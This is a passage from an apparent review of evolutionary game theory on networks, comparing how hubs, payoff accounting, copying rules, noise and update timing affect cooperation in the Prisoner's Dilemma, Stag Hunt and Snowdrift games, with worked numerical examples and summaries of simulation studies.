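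Links between hubs matter because a hub that has just switched to cooperation needs other cooperating contacts. Poncela, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues (2009), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma game in Random Scale-Free Graphs*, studied randomised scale-free networks with 4,000 agents and S = 0. On Barabási–Albert networks, the agents that always cooperate form a single connected cluster held together by hubs. On the randomised networks, fewer agents always cooperated, and they sometimes formed several separate clusters. Agents that kept switching accounted for most of the cooperation there. Cooperation still survived to higher values of T than on Erdős–Rényi networks.

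A scale-free distribution of degrees may not help cooperation at all if the rest of the network's structure is unfavourable. Li, Wu and colleagues (2009), in *Prisoner's dilemma in structured scale-free networks*, found a scale-free network that inhibits cooperation. They argue that this happens because old, well-connected agents show no tendency to be in contact with one another, which makes the paths through the network long. Pinheiro and Hartmann (2017), in *Intermediate Levels of Network Heterogeneity Provide the Best Evolutionary Outcomes*, find that the most unequal networks are not the best for cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

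### When S is clearly negative

Much of the evidence on hubs in the Prisoner's Dilemma comes from studies that set S = 0, including the 2005 study, the simulations by Szolnoki and colleagues and by Poncela and colleagues, and most of Masuda's simulations. At S = 0, a cooperating hub loses nothing to its defecting contacts, no matter how many it has.

An approximation by Poncela and colleagues, in which every contact is equally likely to cooperate, shows how much this matters. At S = 0, a cooperator earns more than a defector if it has more than T times as many contacts. At T = 1.2, for example, a cooperator with 25 contacts earns more than a defector with 20. If T stays at 1.2 but S = -0.4 and half the contacts cooperate, a cooperator earns 0.3 per contact and a defector 0.6, so the cooperator needs more than twice as many contacts to earn more. If fewer than 29% of its contacts cooperate,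 a cooperator's average payoff per contact is negative, so having more contacts lowers its total payoff.

Simulations over the whole plane also show that a low S hinders cooperation more than a high T does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma square, Santos and colleagues found that the lowest S at which cooperation survives changes little with T. On Barabási–Albert networks with eight contacts on average, *Cooperation on Social Networks and Its Robustness* reports that cooperators average only 14% of the population over the whole square. Hubs therefore protect cooperation in a limited part of the Prisoner's Dilemma, close to its border with Snowdrift.

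Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm (2024), in *Other ways of computing payoffs and other decision rules*, repeated the experiment with 10,000 agents and two clearly negative values of S. At T = 1.1875 and S = -0.1875, a Barabási–Albert network with an average of four contacts per agent reached almost full cooperation after a few thousand rounds. At the same payoffs, defection prevailed on networks with the same average but similar numbers of contacts for all agents. At T = 1.375 and S = -0.375, the network with hubs also reached full defection, within a few hundred rounds.

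The example with S = -0.4 and T = 1.2 probably also ends in defection on such a network. T is lower than in the run that failed, but so is S, which matters more. At T = 0.5, cooperation wins even on random networks without hubs. The outcome at T = 0.8 is harder to predict. Hubs help cooperators resist in some Stag Hunts where defection is risk-dominant, but at S = -0.4 a newly cooperating hub needs many cooperating contacts to keep its followers from exploiting it.

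The initial share of cooperators also matters. At T = 1.1875 and S = -0.1875, Izquierdo and colleagues got very little cooperation when 20% of agents cooperated at first, and usually none when 10% did. Few hubs cooperate at the start of such runs, and those that do have mostly defecting contacts.

### Total or average payoff

The main objection to these results is that a hub earns a lot because it plays often, not because it plays well. Szolnoki and colleagues tested how much depends on this by mixing the two ways of counting:

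payoff = α × total + (1 - α) × average per contact.

On Barabási–Albert networks with an average of four contacts per player and S = 0, cooperators predominated for every T between 1 and 2 when players compared only total payoffs (α = 1). When players compared only average payoffs (α = 0), cooperators almost disappeared above T = 1.2, much as they do on networks where all players have the same number of contacts. Cooperation declined steadily as α fell from 1 to 0.

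Averaging payoffs over contacts reverses the comparison between A and its followers in the two-hub example. At T = 1.2 and S = -0.4, A starts with an average of 5.6/21, or 0.27. Each defecting follower's only contact is A, which cooperates, so the follower averages 1.2. The followers no longer copy A, but A may copy them. The chance that A switches to defection in the first round rises from about 1% with total payoffs to 29% with averages.

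A cooperating hub averages at most 1, even when all its contacts cooperate, so a single defecting follower always earns more when T is above 1. Below T = 1, the hub can keep cooperating. If 19 of A's 20 followers cooperate, A averages 0.87, more than the defecting follower earns at T = 0.8. Crossing T = 1 therefore affects hubs directly when payoffs are averaged, but not when they are totalled.

In Szolnoki and colleagues' simulations of partial averaging at T = 1.5, most hubs cooperated until payoffs were almost fully averaged, even when few other agents did. But these hubs switched strategies much more often than they did with total payoffs, so they could not keep their contacts cooperating. Strategies still spread mainly from agents with many contacts to agents with few, and this direction reversed only with complete averaging.

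### A cost for each contact

Masuda kept total payoffs but subtracted an amount h from every agent's payoff for each contact, which matters only when agents have unequal numbers of contacts. In the two-hub example, a hub loses 21h and a follower loses h. With S = 0, T = 1.2 and half the followers cooperating, A earns less than its defecting followers once h is above 0.44.

In Masuda's simulations with S = 0, hubs lost their influence at a smaller cost:

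| Cost per contact | Where the network with hubs had more cooperation |
|---|---|
| Below 0.24 | over a wide range of T |
| 0.3 | T from 1 to 1.4 |
| 0.6 | T from 1 to 1.1 |
| 1 | nowhere |

From h = 0.24 upwards, agents with fewer contacts earned more, so their strategies spread to the hubs. At about h = 2, agents with few contacts could keep their initial strategies for more than 300,000 rounds. The share of cooperators declined so slowly that after 5,000 rounds it was still close to the starting 50% at every T, so this result is not evidence that hubs favour cooperation.

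The advantage also shrinks when S is negative. When Izquierdo and colleagues subtracted 0.25 from every payoff in their successful run at T = 1.1875, cooperation fell substantially. Masuda found that costs of 0.5 and 1 removed the advantage over much of the payoff plane, including much of the Stag Hunt.

A cost per contact has the same effect as subtracting a constant from every payoff. Luthi, Tomassini and Pestelacci (2009), in *Evolutionary Games on Networks and Payoff Invariance Under Replicator Dynamics*, tested both adding and subtracting a constant in Snowdrift, on networks of 4,900 agents with four contacts on average. The scale-free network had less cooperation than the lattice when they subtracted 1 from every payoff, and no more than a random network when they added 1. Setting P = 0 on a network with hubs therefore assumes that a contact between two defectors neither benefits nor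 harms them.

### When totals are the right measure

Luthi and colleagues defend total payoffs by pointing out that people differ in how many relationships they have, perhaps because of better social skills or more opportunities. They think average payoffs make more sense if an agent with many contacts has less time for each, or if maintaining contacts uses up resources. By this reasoning, totals would suit a trader who profits from every customer, and averages would suit someone who divides a fixed number of free evenings among friends. In biology, totals fit if every encounter adds to the resources available for reproduction.

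Some model settings have nearly the same effect as averaging payoffs. For example, if each agent plays with only one random contact per round, a hub plays no more often than anyone else. With this setting, Izquierdo and colleagues found that the whole population defected within a few rounds at T = 1.1875 and S = -0.1875.

Luthi and colleagues propose a third measure. From each payoff they subtract the amount an agent can guarantee itself whatever the other does, then add up the results. This keeps the benefit of many contacts, but adding a constant to all payoffs no longer has any effect. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt, the guaranteed payoff is P, so when P = 0 their measure equals the ordinary total that Santos and colleagues used. In Snowdrift it differs, because an agent can guarantee itself S by cooperating.

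This resolves the mathematical objection but not the practical one. The third measure cancels any cost per contact, so using it means assuming that such a cost does not affect whom agents copy. If a hub incurs a cost for each contact and others see only its payoff after those costs, Masuda's calculation is the relevant one.

The effect of hubs also depends on how an agent's total cost changes with its number of contacts. In Masuda's model, a hub bears a higher total cost than other agents. *Population Structure Induces a Symmetry Breaking Favoring the Emergence of Cooperation* (Pacheco, Pinheiro and Santos, 2009) studies a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the benefit an agent receives can depend on how much the other contributes. Suppose each cooperator has the same fixed amount to contribute and divides it among its contacts. A cooperating hub then contributes no more in total than any other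 cooperator, but it receives the full contribution of each follower that has no other contacts. Under these conditions, unequal numbers of contacts can help cooperation even more.

### Measured social networks

Barabási–Albert networks differ from measured social networks in ways that could affect the result. *Cooperation on Social Networks and Its Robustness* lists clustering values from 0.34 to 0.66 for co-authorship networks in five fields, compared with 0.01 for a Barabási–Albert network of 4,000 agents. Well-connected researchers also tend to write with other well-connected researchers, and social networks usually have smaller hubs and clearer communities than Barabási–Albert networks.

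The study generated many artificial networks with these properties instead of relying on one measured network. Under proportional imitation with total payoffs, the average share of cooperators in the Prisoner's Dilemma square was 13.5%, almost the same as the 14.1% on Barabási–Albert networks. The study attributes this mainly to clusters and communities, where cooperators can protect one another, and less to hubs. When payoffs were averaged instead of totalled, the remaining cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma disappeared on both kinds of network. Cooperation also fell when agents occasionally moved to another part of the network and formed new links there, and it disappeared if they moved often enough.

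Zhang, Aziz-Alaoui and colleagues (2014), in *Emergence of Cooperation in Non-scale-free Networks*, conclude that unequal numbers of contacts may be neither necessary nor sufficient for widespread cooperation. They cite an experiment in which this inequality did not help people cooperate, and in their own simulations random networks could produce more cooperation than scale-free ones.

Recent theory gives a more exact account for average payoffs. Wang, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary dynamics of pairwise and group cooperation in heterogeneous social networks*, analyse a Prisoner's Dilemma in which a cooperator pays c to give a contact b. In each step, a random agent copies one of its contacts, with a slight preference for those that earn more. Cooperation counts as favoured if a single cooperator in a population of N has a chance above 1/N of taking over. When all links are equally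 strong, their approximation reduces to

b/c > (N - 2η) / (N/z - 2η),

where z is the average degree and η is the average of the squared degrees divided by z². If all degrees are equal, η is 1, and it grows as they become more unequal.

For 100 agents with four contacts on average, increasing η from 1 to 2.07, the value for one of the scale-free networks studied, raises the b/c required for cooperation from about 4.3 to 4.6. Unequal numbers of contacts therefore make cooperation slightly harder. With 10,000 agents, the threshold is almost exactly 4 for both values of η.

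This changes if links differ in strength. Wang and colleagues made each link's strength inversely proportional to the product of the two agents' degrees, which weakens links between hubs and strengthens those between agents with few contacts. Cooperation then needed a lower b/c on scale-free networks than on networks with equal degrees. The threshold fell from 7.35 to 3.68 in a measured network of 34 karate club members, and it also fell in all 13 larger real-world contact datasets they tested, including Facebook, email and collaboration networks.

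In the karate club, mutual cooperation arose most easily between members with few contacts and rarely between hubs. When players compare total payoffs, strong connections between hubs help cooperation because cooperating hubs earn the most and support one another. When players compare average payoffs, hubs lose that advantage, and cooperation does better when the connections between hubs are weak.

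## Why some populations never settle

If an average of 50% of agents cooperate over time, every agent may cooperate half the time, or some may always cooperate while others rarely do. To tell these cases apart, Gómez-Gardeñes, Campillo and colleagues tracked individual agents in *Dynamical Organization of Cooperation in Complex Topologies* (2007).

Researchers simulated the weak Prisoner's Dilemma on Erdős–Rényi random networks and on Barabási–Albert networks, with 4,000 agents and an average of four contacts each. Half the agents cooperated at first, and all updated simultaneously by proportional imitation. The researchers ran each simulation for at least 5,000 rounds, continuing until the share of cooperators steadied, and then recorded every agent's choices for another 10,000 rounds. They repeated this for at least 1,000 combinations of networks and starting choices.

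Some agents cooperated in every recorded round, and some defected in every round. The rest kept switching, and these fluctuating agents were the largest group over a wide range of b.

### Permanent and fluctuating agents

The five-agent network from the first section contains all three kinds. With S = -0.4, T = 0.8 and proportional imitation, the triangle always cooperates, agent 5 at the end of the tail always defects, and agent 4 between them switches indefinitely. Poncela, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues, in *Robustness of Cooperation in the Evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma on Complex Networks* (2007), split the average accordingly:

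average cooperation = share of permanent cooperators + (share of fluctuating agents × the fraction of time they cooperate).

For the five agents this gives:

| T | Permanent cooperators | Agent 4's time cooperating | Average cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | all five | always | 100% |
| 0.8 | three | 73% | 60% + 20% × 0.73 = 75% |
| 1 | three | 50% | 60% + 20% × 0.50 = 70% |
| 1.2 | three | 31% | 60% + 20% × 0.31 = 66% |

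When T crosses 1, agent 4 spends more of its time defecting, but no agent moves from one group to another. The groups change at T = 0.6, below which everyone ends up cooperating, and at T = 1.6, above which agent 3 starts to copy agent 4.

Agent 4 sits between the two permanent groups because a permanent cooperator and a permanent defector can be contacts only if they earn exactly the same. If one kept earning more, the other would eventually copy it. In the weak Prisoner's Dilemma, a cooperator's total is a whole number and a defector's is a multiple of b. At b = 1.5 they can tie, for example when the cooperator has three cooperating contacts and the defector has two. Poncela and colleagues point out that no such tie is possible when b is irrational. In that case, any path from a permanent cooperator to a permanent defector must pass through at least one fluctuating agent.

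By the same argument, a mix of cooperators and defectors on a connected network cannot stay fixed under proportional imitation unless every cooperator earns exactly as much as each neighbouring defector. Otherwise the population either becomes uniform or keeps switching. Under imitate-the-best, a mix can stay fixed because a cooperator does not copy a better-paid defector if it has a cooperating neighbour that earns even more.

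### One core or several

Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues call a connected group of permanent cooperators a core. With S = 0, a core member with n cooperating contacts earns n, and a defector with m cooperating contacts earns mb. The member will not switch to defection if none of its defecting contacts has more than n/b cooperating contacts.

A chain of cooperators is weak at its ends, because the last agent may have only one cooperating contact. It then earns 1 and can copy any defector that earns b. In a closed loop, such as a triangle, every member has at least two cooperating contacts and so earns at least 2. A defector whose only cooperating contact is in the loop can break it only if b is above 2. The stars that preserved cooperation under imitate-the-best are not enough here, because an outer agent may compare itself with a defector instead of the centre.

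The simulations fit this account. Poncela and colleagues found that the few permanent cooperators remaining on random networks at high b formed loops. The probability that a random network had any core dropped suddenly to zero at b = 2. On Barabási–Albert networks, this probability was still 1 at b = 2 and declined gradually at higher b.

The two kinds of network also differ on the way to that point:

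| As b rises from 1 | Random network | Barabási–Albert network |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent cooperators | fall abruptly | fall smoothly |
| Fluctuating agents | rise to almost everyone, then drop suddenly | stay well below the whole population, then decline smoothly |
| Cores of cooperators | one at first, then several | always one |
| Clusters of permanent defectors | several, which merge into one before b = 2 | several, until everyone defects |

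At b = 1, everyone cooperated permanently on both random and Barabási–Albert networks. Just above b = 1, permanent cooperators still accounted for nearly all the cooperation on random networks. At moderate values of b, the Barabási–Albert networks came to have more permanent cooperators than the random ones.

On Barabási–Albert networks, hubs hold the permanent cooperators together in a single core, because each hub belongs to many loops that would otherwise be separate. These networks also have more short loops than random networks do, with about 20 times as many triangles for 4,000 agents, by the formulas that Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues use. Agents deep inside a large core have no fluctuating contacts and so no defector to copy. As b rises, the core loses its outer layers first and its hubs last. On a random network, the permanent cooperators are scattered in small cores, so more of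 them have fluctuating contacts. These contacts defect more of the time as b rises, and the cores break down quickly.

The single core may be specific to the Barabási–Albert method. When Poncela and colleagues made the networks slightly less unequal, a few runs produced more than one core, and the number grew as the networks became more like random ones.

A clearly negative S makes loops of cooperators much easier for defectors to invade. At S = -0.4, a loop member with four contacts, two of them outside the loop, earns 1.2 when both outside contacts defect. A defector with one cooperating contact can therefore invade once T is above 1.2, rather than 2 as at S = 0. If loop members have five contacts, the limit falls to 0.8. The examples with T = 1.2 and T = 0.8 are therefore exact ties for loops with four and five contacts per member, respectively. Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues checked that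 their results hold when S is slightly below zero, but this gives little evidence about S = -0.4.

### What the starting share changes

Poncela and colleagues repeated the simulations with different initial shares of cooperators. On random networks with high b, cooperation survived only if the initial share was above a threshold. On Barabási–Albert networks, some cooperation survived from any positive initial share, for values of b at which the two strategies can coexist. On both types of network, the final average level of cooperation rose with the initial share, then levelled off well before that share reached 100%.

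On random networks, starting with more cooperators led to more cooperation because fewer agents became permanent defectors and more became fluctuating agents, which cooperate some of the time. The share of permanent cooperators was the same however many agents cooperated at the start. Poncela and colleagues conclude that network structure largely determines how many agents cooperate permanently.

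On Barabási–Albert networks, the starting state made little difference only above b = 1.7, because nearly all agents with more than a certain number of contacts then cooperated permanently and hardly any others did. Below b = 1.7, the starting state had a moderate effect on the number of permanent cooperators.

These results are for S = 0, where a cooperating hub surrounded by defectors loses nothing. At the clearly negative S in the previous section, a low starting share of cooperators left very little cooperation even on a network with hubs.

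### When a population is certain to settle

A population has settled when no agent would change its choice if it revised again. The agents may then all make the same choice or remain split between the two choices. Several theorems give conditions under which a population must settle, and all of them assume that agents revise one at a time.

*Evolutionary Matrix-Game Dynamics Under Imitation in Heterogeneous Populations* (Fu and Ramazi, 2020) studies the complete network, where each agent copies the highest earner in the whole population. Agents can have different payoffs, just as companies selling the same product may have different costs. The population always settles if every agent has either Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs or coordination payoffs (R > T and P > S), which include all Stag Hunt payoffs.

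In a Prisoner's Dilemma where all agents have the same contacts, the number of cooperators cannot fluctuate forever. If it did, it would repeatedly fall to some lowest value and rise again. Fu and Ramazi show that at this value the highest total payoff available to any agent must come from cooperating. But in a Prisoner's Dilemma each agent can earn more by defecting, however many others cooperate, so no such value exists. The lasting fluctuations that Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues found in the Prisoner's Dilemma therefore depend on agents having different contacts. On a complete network, their copying rule leads to full defection too.

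A population whose agents do better by choosing the opposite of what others choose, as in Snowdrift, can fluctuate even when everyone plays everyone else. In one of Fu and Ramazi's examples, 100 agents share the same payoff matrix and the two choices would give equal payoffs at 50.5 cooperators, so the number of cooperators alternates between 50 and 51 forever.

A second example has four kinds of payoffs. Of the 100 agents, 82 do better by choosing the opposite of what others choose, and the other 18 have coordination payoffs. All runs started from the same 35 cooperators and differed only in the random order of revisions. One run settled after 59 revisions. The others entered a range of 37 to 63 cooperators, which the population can never leave and in which it can never settle.

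On other networks, imitators need a stricter condition. Sakhaei, Maleki and Ramazi (2022), in *Equilibration Analysis and Control of Coordinating Decision-Making Populations*, show that agents using imitate-the-best settle with probability 1 on any network if they revise in random order and

R ≥ S and P ≥ T.

Under this condition, an agent earns at least as much when its opponent makes the same choice as when its opponent makes the other one. If one agent switches to cooperation, its cooperating contacts therefore earn at least as much as before, and its defecting contacts earn no more. Any agent that would have copied a cooperator still does, so any further switches this causes are also to cooperation.

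The standard Stag Hunt does not meet this condition because T is above P. A defector therefore gains when a contact starts to cooperate, and others may then copy that defector. This happens in the tail of the five-agent network at T = 0.8. When agent 4 starts to cooperate, agent 5's total rises from 0 to 0.8, which is more than agent 4 earns.

The condition holds in a variant with R > P > T > S, where hare hunters do better if the other also hunts hare. At S = -0.4 and T = -0.2, for example, agent 5 loses 0.2 when agent 4 starts to cooperate, so it copies agent 4 and the whole network cooperates. The simplest Stag Hunt, in which a hare is always worth the same, only just meets the condition because T = P. The Prisoner's Dilemma always fails it. The condition does not hold at T = 0.5, T = 0.8 or T = 1.2.

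Sakhaei and colleagues also show that best responders settle whenever R > T and P > S, which holds in every Stag Hunt, although they often settle in a mixture of cooperators and defectors. *The lower convergence tendency of imitators compared to best responders* (Cao, Riehl and Ramazi, 2022) examines this difference between the two rules. The difference arises because a best responder considers only its contacts' choices, while an imitator also reacts to their earnings, which depend on agents further away.

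When the condition fails, a population may still settle, but this is no longer guaranteed. At T = 0.8, both the ring and the five-agent network settle under imitate-the-best.

Sakhaei and colleagues prove that networks mixing imitators with best responders are also guaranteed to settle if payoffs meet both conditions. *Control of Asynchronous Imitation Dynamics on Networks* (2017) shows that when a settled network of imitators meets the stricter condition, paying agents extra for one of the choices always moves the network to the same new settled state.

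The theorem gives no useful limit on the waiting time. Sakhaei and colleagues number the agents and write down one fixed sequence of revisions that settles the population from any starting state. For three agents it is 1, 2, 1, 3, 2, 1, 2, 1. A random order will contain this sequence sooner or later, which proves the result. But for 100 agents the sequence has 328,450 steps, so the chance of seeing it in any realistic run is practically zero. Populations may settle much sooner by other routes.

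### Cycles, random switching and slow endings

A population that is still changing after a long simulation may be repeating a fixed cycle, switching at random with no way to stop, or heading towards a uniform state it has not yet reached.

Cycles can occur even when the update rule is deterministic. In one example with 17 agents, a central defector is linked to four agents who start as cooperators, and each of these is linked to one corner of its own triangle of cooperators. This population cycles when all agents update simultaneously using imitate-the-best, with S = -0.4 and T = 0.8.

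| | When the four cooperate | When the four defect |
|---|---|---|
| Central defector earns | 3.2 | 0 |
| Each of the four earns | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| The triangle corner next to it earns | 3 | 1.6 |
| Next choice of the four | defect | cooperate |

The four agents switch back and forth together forever, and no other agent changes. The same cycle occurs for all T between 0.75 and 1.6, including T = 1.2, so it does not depend on whether T is above or below 1. At T = 0.5 the central defector earns only 2, so the four keep cooperating.

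This cycle also requires the four to switch at the same time. If agents revise one at a time at T = 0.8, the first of the four to switch reduces the central defector's total to 2.4. That is too low for the other three to copy the defector but higher than the triangle corner's 1.6, so the network stops changing.

A fixed order of revisions can also create a cycle. Sakhaei and colleagues give an example with three agents in a circle, each of which copies the next regardless of earnings. If agents 1 and 3 start with one choice and agent 2 with the other, and they always revise in the order 1, 2, 3, they cycle through the same six arrangements forever. If they revise in random order instead, they soon all make the same choice.

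Under proportional imitation, agent 4 in the five-agent network switches strategies in no fixed pattern. It never settles, because the agents in the triangle never copy it and agent 5 never starts to cooperate.

The Fermi rule allows those switches, so the same five agents must eventually become uniform. How long this takes depends on β, which sets how rarely agents copy someone who earns less. At T = 0.8, agent 5 earns 0.2 more than agent 4 when agent 4 cooperates. At β = 10, agent 5 copies agent 4 in about 12% of such rounds, and the network usually becomes uniform within a few dozen rounds. At β = 100, the probability is about 2 in a billion, and the network takes more than a billion rounds to become uniform. A simulation of 10,000 rounds at β = 100 would almost certainly show agent 4 fluctuating between two permanent groups, just as under proportional imitation.

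In Snowdrift on the complete network, a small change in the model can determine whether fluctuation lasts forever or eventually ends. In Fu and Ramazi's example, only one agent revises at a time, so the number of cooperators can only move between 50 and 51. In the similar mixture that *On the Imitation Strategy for Games on Graphs* analyses, many agents can switch in the same round by chance, so the mixture must end, though only after an exponentially long time.

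Researchers can also mistake an agent that rarely switches for one that never does. An agent that switches on average once in 100,000 rounds has about a 90% chance of not switching during the 10,000 rounds that Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues recorded. In the run by Szolnoki and colleagues from the previous section, the last defecting hub switched only after about 16,000 rounds, and until then it would have looked like a permanent defector.

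A steady average share of cooperators does not show whether a population will keep fluctuating. Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues required the slope of this share to be below 0.01 over 1,000 rounds. If they measured the slope per round, the test excludes almost nothing, because a share cannot change by more than 1 in total. They have better evidence from larger networks and different observation times, which gave the same results.

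A population that can never settle may still look almost settled. One of Fu and Ramazi's runs spent most of its 100,000 revisions alternating between 37 and 38 cooperators but occasionally climbed as high as 63. Someone who watched only part of that run would have underestimated how widely it fluctuated.

With a deterministic rule and simultaneous updating, a population that returns to an earlier arrangement will repeat the same cycle forever, but the first repeat may come late. The textbook chapter *Part III. Spatial interactions on a grid* illustrates this with Conway's Game of Life, a deterministic model without payoffs in which cells on a grid turn on and off. On a 50 × 50 grid, one starting pattern entered a 200-step cycle after 467 steps. With a single cell of that pattern changed, the grid entered a two-step cycle, but only after 2,083 steps.

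If the rule is random, a proof must establish which switches are possible, however unlikely. The simplest way to check that a group of cooperators is safe from a neighbouring defector is to assume that all the defector's contacts cooperate. In the five-agent network at T = 0.8, agent 4 could then earn at most 1.6 by defecting. Agent 3 earns at least that much, so the triangle is safe whatever agent 5 does. At T = 1.2, agent 4 could earn 2.4 if agent 5 cooperated, so the triangle is safe only because agent 5 never does.

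Many of the loops on random networks would fail the simple check. A loop member that earns 2 may have a fluctuating contact with four contacts of its own. If that contact defected while all four of its contacts cooperated, it would earn 4b. Unless something prevents this, the loop will eventually break, and some of the permanent cooperators in the simulations may just switch very rarely.

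## What changes when the copying rule, the noise or the order of updating changes

On the ring with S = -0.4 and T = 0.8, changing only the copying rule changed the outcome. Proportional imitation led to full defection, while imitate-the-best left a quarter of the agents cooperating. In 2012, Roca and colleagues compared these two rules and best response on several kinds of network, each with 10,000 agents, half of them cooperating at the start. They varied the payoffs along one line through each game, using a number r between 0 and 1 to measure how severe the dilemma was.

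| Game | T | S |
|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | r | -r |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1 + r | -r |
| Snowdrift | 1 + r | 1 - r |

### The same outcome without a network, different outcomes with one

In both the Stag Hunt and the Prisoner's Dilemma, when everyone meets everyone, best response leads to the same final state as the two copying rules, because in a large population the better-paid choice is also the best response. On the Stag Hunt line the threshold x_e equals r, so a population that starts half cooperating ends in full cooperation if r is below 0.5 and in full defection if r is above 0.5.

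In Snowdrift, imitate-the-best and best response lead to different outcomes even without a network if all agents revise at once. When the share of cooperators is slightly below x_e, imitate-the-best makes everyone cooperate, and the population stays there. Best response also makes everyone cooperate, but in the next round everyone defects, and the whole population keeps switching between the two. If each agent revises only with a small probability per round, both rules keep the share of cooperators close to x_e.

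On networks, the rules also diverge in the other two games. The table compares each result with the complete network.

| Network | Imitate-the-best | Proportional imitation | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice, eight contacts | much more cooperation in both games | more in the Stag Hunt, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma only at low r | little change |
| Random, eight contacts (Stag Hunt only) | more cooperation | almost no change | little change |
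| Scale-free, eight contacts on average | little gain in the Stag Hunt, some in the Prisoner's Dilemma | little gain in the Stag Hunt, the largest gain of the three in the Prisoner's Dilemma | little change |

Under imitate-the-best on the lattice with eight contacts, cooperators advance along straight borders when T < 5/3 + S, which corresponds to r up to 0.83 in the Stag Hunt and 0.33 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Under proportional imitation, agents along a border switch at different times, so the border becomes rough. Clusters then grow more slowly, and only when payoffs are milder.

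The effect of hubs also depends on the copying rule. In their 2009 review, Roca and colleagues found that under imitate-the-best, cooperation in the Stag Hunt fell as degrees became more unequal. Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma was highest on Erdős–Rényi networks, whose degrees vary only moderately.

The review also traces an apparent contradiction between two well-known results to their different copying rules. Nowak and May, using imitate-the-best, had found that a lattice greatly helps cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In 2004 Christoph Hauert and Michael Doebeli, using proportional imitation, found that it often hurts cooperation in Snowdrift, although Snowdrift is the milder game. They attributed the difference to how clusters grow in the two games. When Roca and colleagues ran both games under both rules, the rule mattered more than the game. In both games the lattice helped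 cooperation at low T and hurt it at high T, with the change at about T = 1.7 under imitate-the-best and about T = 1.15 under proportional imitation.

### Why best response removes most of the network's effect

An agent whose contacts all cooperate cannot switch to defection by copying them, but it can under best response. At T = 1.2, an agent with eight cooperating contacts earns 8 by cooperating and would earn 9.6 by defecting, so it defects. Roca and colleagues say this is why neither clusters nor cooperating hubs can protect cooperation under best response.

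Hubs also lose the advantage their earnings gave them, because a best-responding agent's choice depends only on the share of its contacts that cooperate. An agent with a hundred contacts therefore makes the same choice as an agent with four when the same share of their contacts cooperate.

In the Stag Hunt under best response, cooperators inside a cluster keep cooperating, but those at its edge may not. On a straight border where each agent has eight contacts, 62.5% of a border cooperator's contacts cooperate, compared with 37.5% for the defector opposite. With S = -0.4 and T = 0.8, an agent cooperates only if more than 67% of its contacts do, so the border cooperators defect and the cluster shrinks. Under imitate-the-best, the cluster grows at the same payoffs. Under best response with T = 0.5, the threshold is 44%, so neither side of a straight border switches. Cooperation can still spread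 where the border has a step, because the defector in the notch has four cooperating contacts out of eight.

Steps like this one probably explain the one exception that Roca and colleagues report. On lattices, best response gave more cooperation than on the complete network when fewer than half the agents cooperated at the start, and less when more than half did. A defector in a notch switches whenever the requirement is below one half, regardless of how many agents cooperate elsewhere. The outcome therefore moves towards the risk-dominant choice whether cooperators start as a minority or a majority. The exception does not depend on triangles, because it also occurs with four contacts, where a defector in a notch has two cooperating contacts.

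### All at once or one at a time

Nowak and May's agents all revise at the same moment. Huberman and Glance objected in *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations* (1993) that social systems seldom have a clock that makes everyone act together. They repeated one of Nowak and May's simulations, which starts with a single defector at the centre of a 99 × 99 lattice of cooperators. Simultaneous updating produced the same symmetrical, ever-changing pattern, but when at most one agent revised at a time, everyone was defecting within about a hundred rounds. In their simulations this happened whenever at least one agent started as a defector.

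Huberman and Glance do not print the value of b, but the pattern they reproduced occurs only between 1.8 and 2. A local count suggests why cooperation fails there. If all agents revise together, a whole column of border defectors switches at once, because each earns 3b, slightly less than the 6 of the cooperators opposite. If they revise one at a time, the advance fails:

1. One border defector switches. It now has three cooperators behind it and defectors on all other sides, so it earns 4, including 1 from playing with itself.
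2. The defectors on either side of it now have four cooperating contacts each and earn 4b, which is at least 7.2.
3. The best-paid cooperators in contact with these agents earn 7. The two defectors therefore keep defecting, and the new cooperator copies them.

Defectors at corners still spread, because 5b is above 9. Defection can thus gain ground while straight borders no longer move the other way.

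The new cooperator can keep cooperating only if 4b is below 7, so this obstacle disappears when b is below 1.75. It is also absent in the running example. Without self-play, at S = -0.4 and T = 1.2, the defectors beside a new cooperator earn 4.8 and the cooperators behind it earn 5.2, so the defectors also switch to cooperation.

Nowak, Sebastian Bonhoeffer and May replied in 1994 with simulations of more payoffs, networks and copying rules. Cooperation survived one-at-a-time updating in many of them. But Grilo and Correia, in *The Influence of Asynchronous Dynamics in the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, point out that Nowak and his colleagues presented their results as pictures of the lattice, which makes the size of the effect hard to judge.

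Later surveys measured the effect of timing, which Roca and colleagues call "the exception rather than the rule". Under proportional imitation, the two orders of updating gave nearly identical results on the lattice with eight contacts, and cooperation changed at almost the same speed. Under imitate-the-best, the important differences were mostly in Snowdrift games with T above 5/3 and S below about 0.3. They place the game Huberman and Glance studied in this region.

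Grilo and Correia found in 2008 that cooperation usually rises when fewer agents update at the same time. They simulated the weak Prisoner's Dilemma with 2,500 agents on lattices, partly rewired lattices, random networks and scale-free networks. In each round, every agent revised its strategy with a probability between 0.1 and 1. A revising agent chose whom to copy from among itself and its contacts, with probability proportional to average payoff raised to a power d. At d = 1 an agent often copies someone other than the best earner, while at very large d it always copies the best earner.

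Lowering the probability that an agent revises its strategy in a given round increased cooperation in the large majority of simulations. It reduced cooperation only at large d, where agents almost always copy the best earner, which is the only kind of copying Huberman and Glance had tested. The gain was largest at small d, and in some cases cooperation appeared as soon as updating was no longer fully simultaneous. A fixed timetable, in which each agent revised every second, fifth or tenth round, gave nearly the same results as revising at random times. Cooperation therefore depends much more on how many agents revise together than on whether their timing is random.

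The two surveys probably differ because agents sometimes copy a contact that earned less under Grilo and Correia's rule, but never do under proportional imitation.

Under one-at-a-time updating, cooperation can also increase when agents act on old information. When Huberman and Glance let agents use earlier scores, more agents cooperated in the long run, and longer delays led to more cooperation.

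### Noise and the two extinction thresholds

Physicists usually use K for the noise in the Fermi rule, 1/β. Roca and colleagues tested β = 10, 1, 0.1 and 0.01 on lattices with eight contacts and on Barabási–Albert networks. At β = 10 the results resembled those of proportional imitation. As β fell, the network made less difference, because agents hardly reacted to payoffs.

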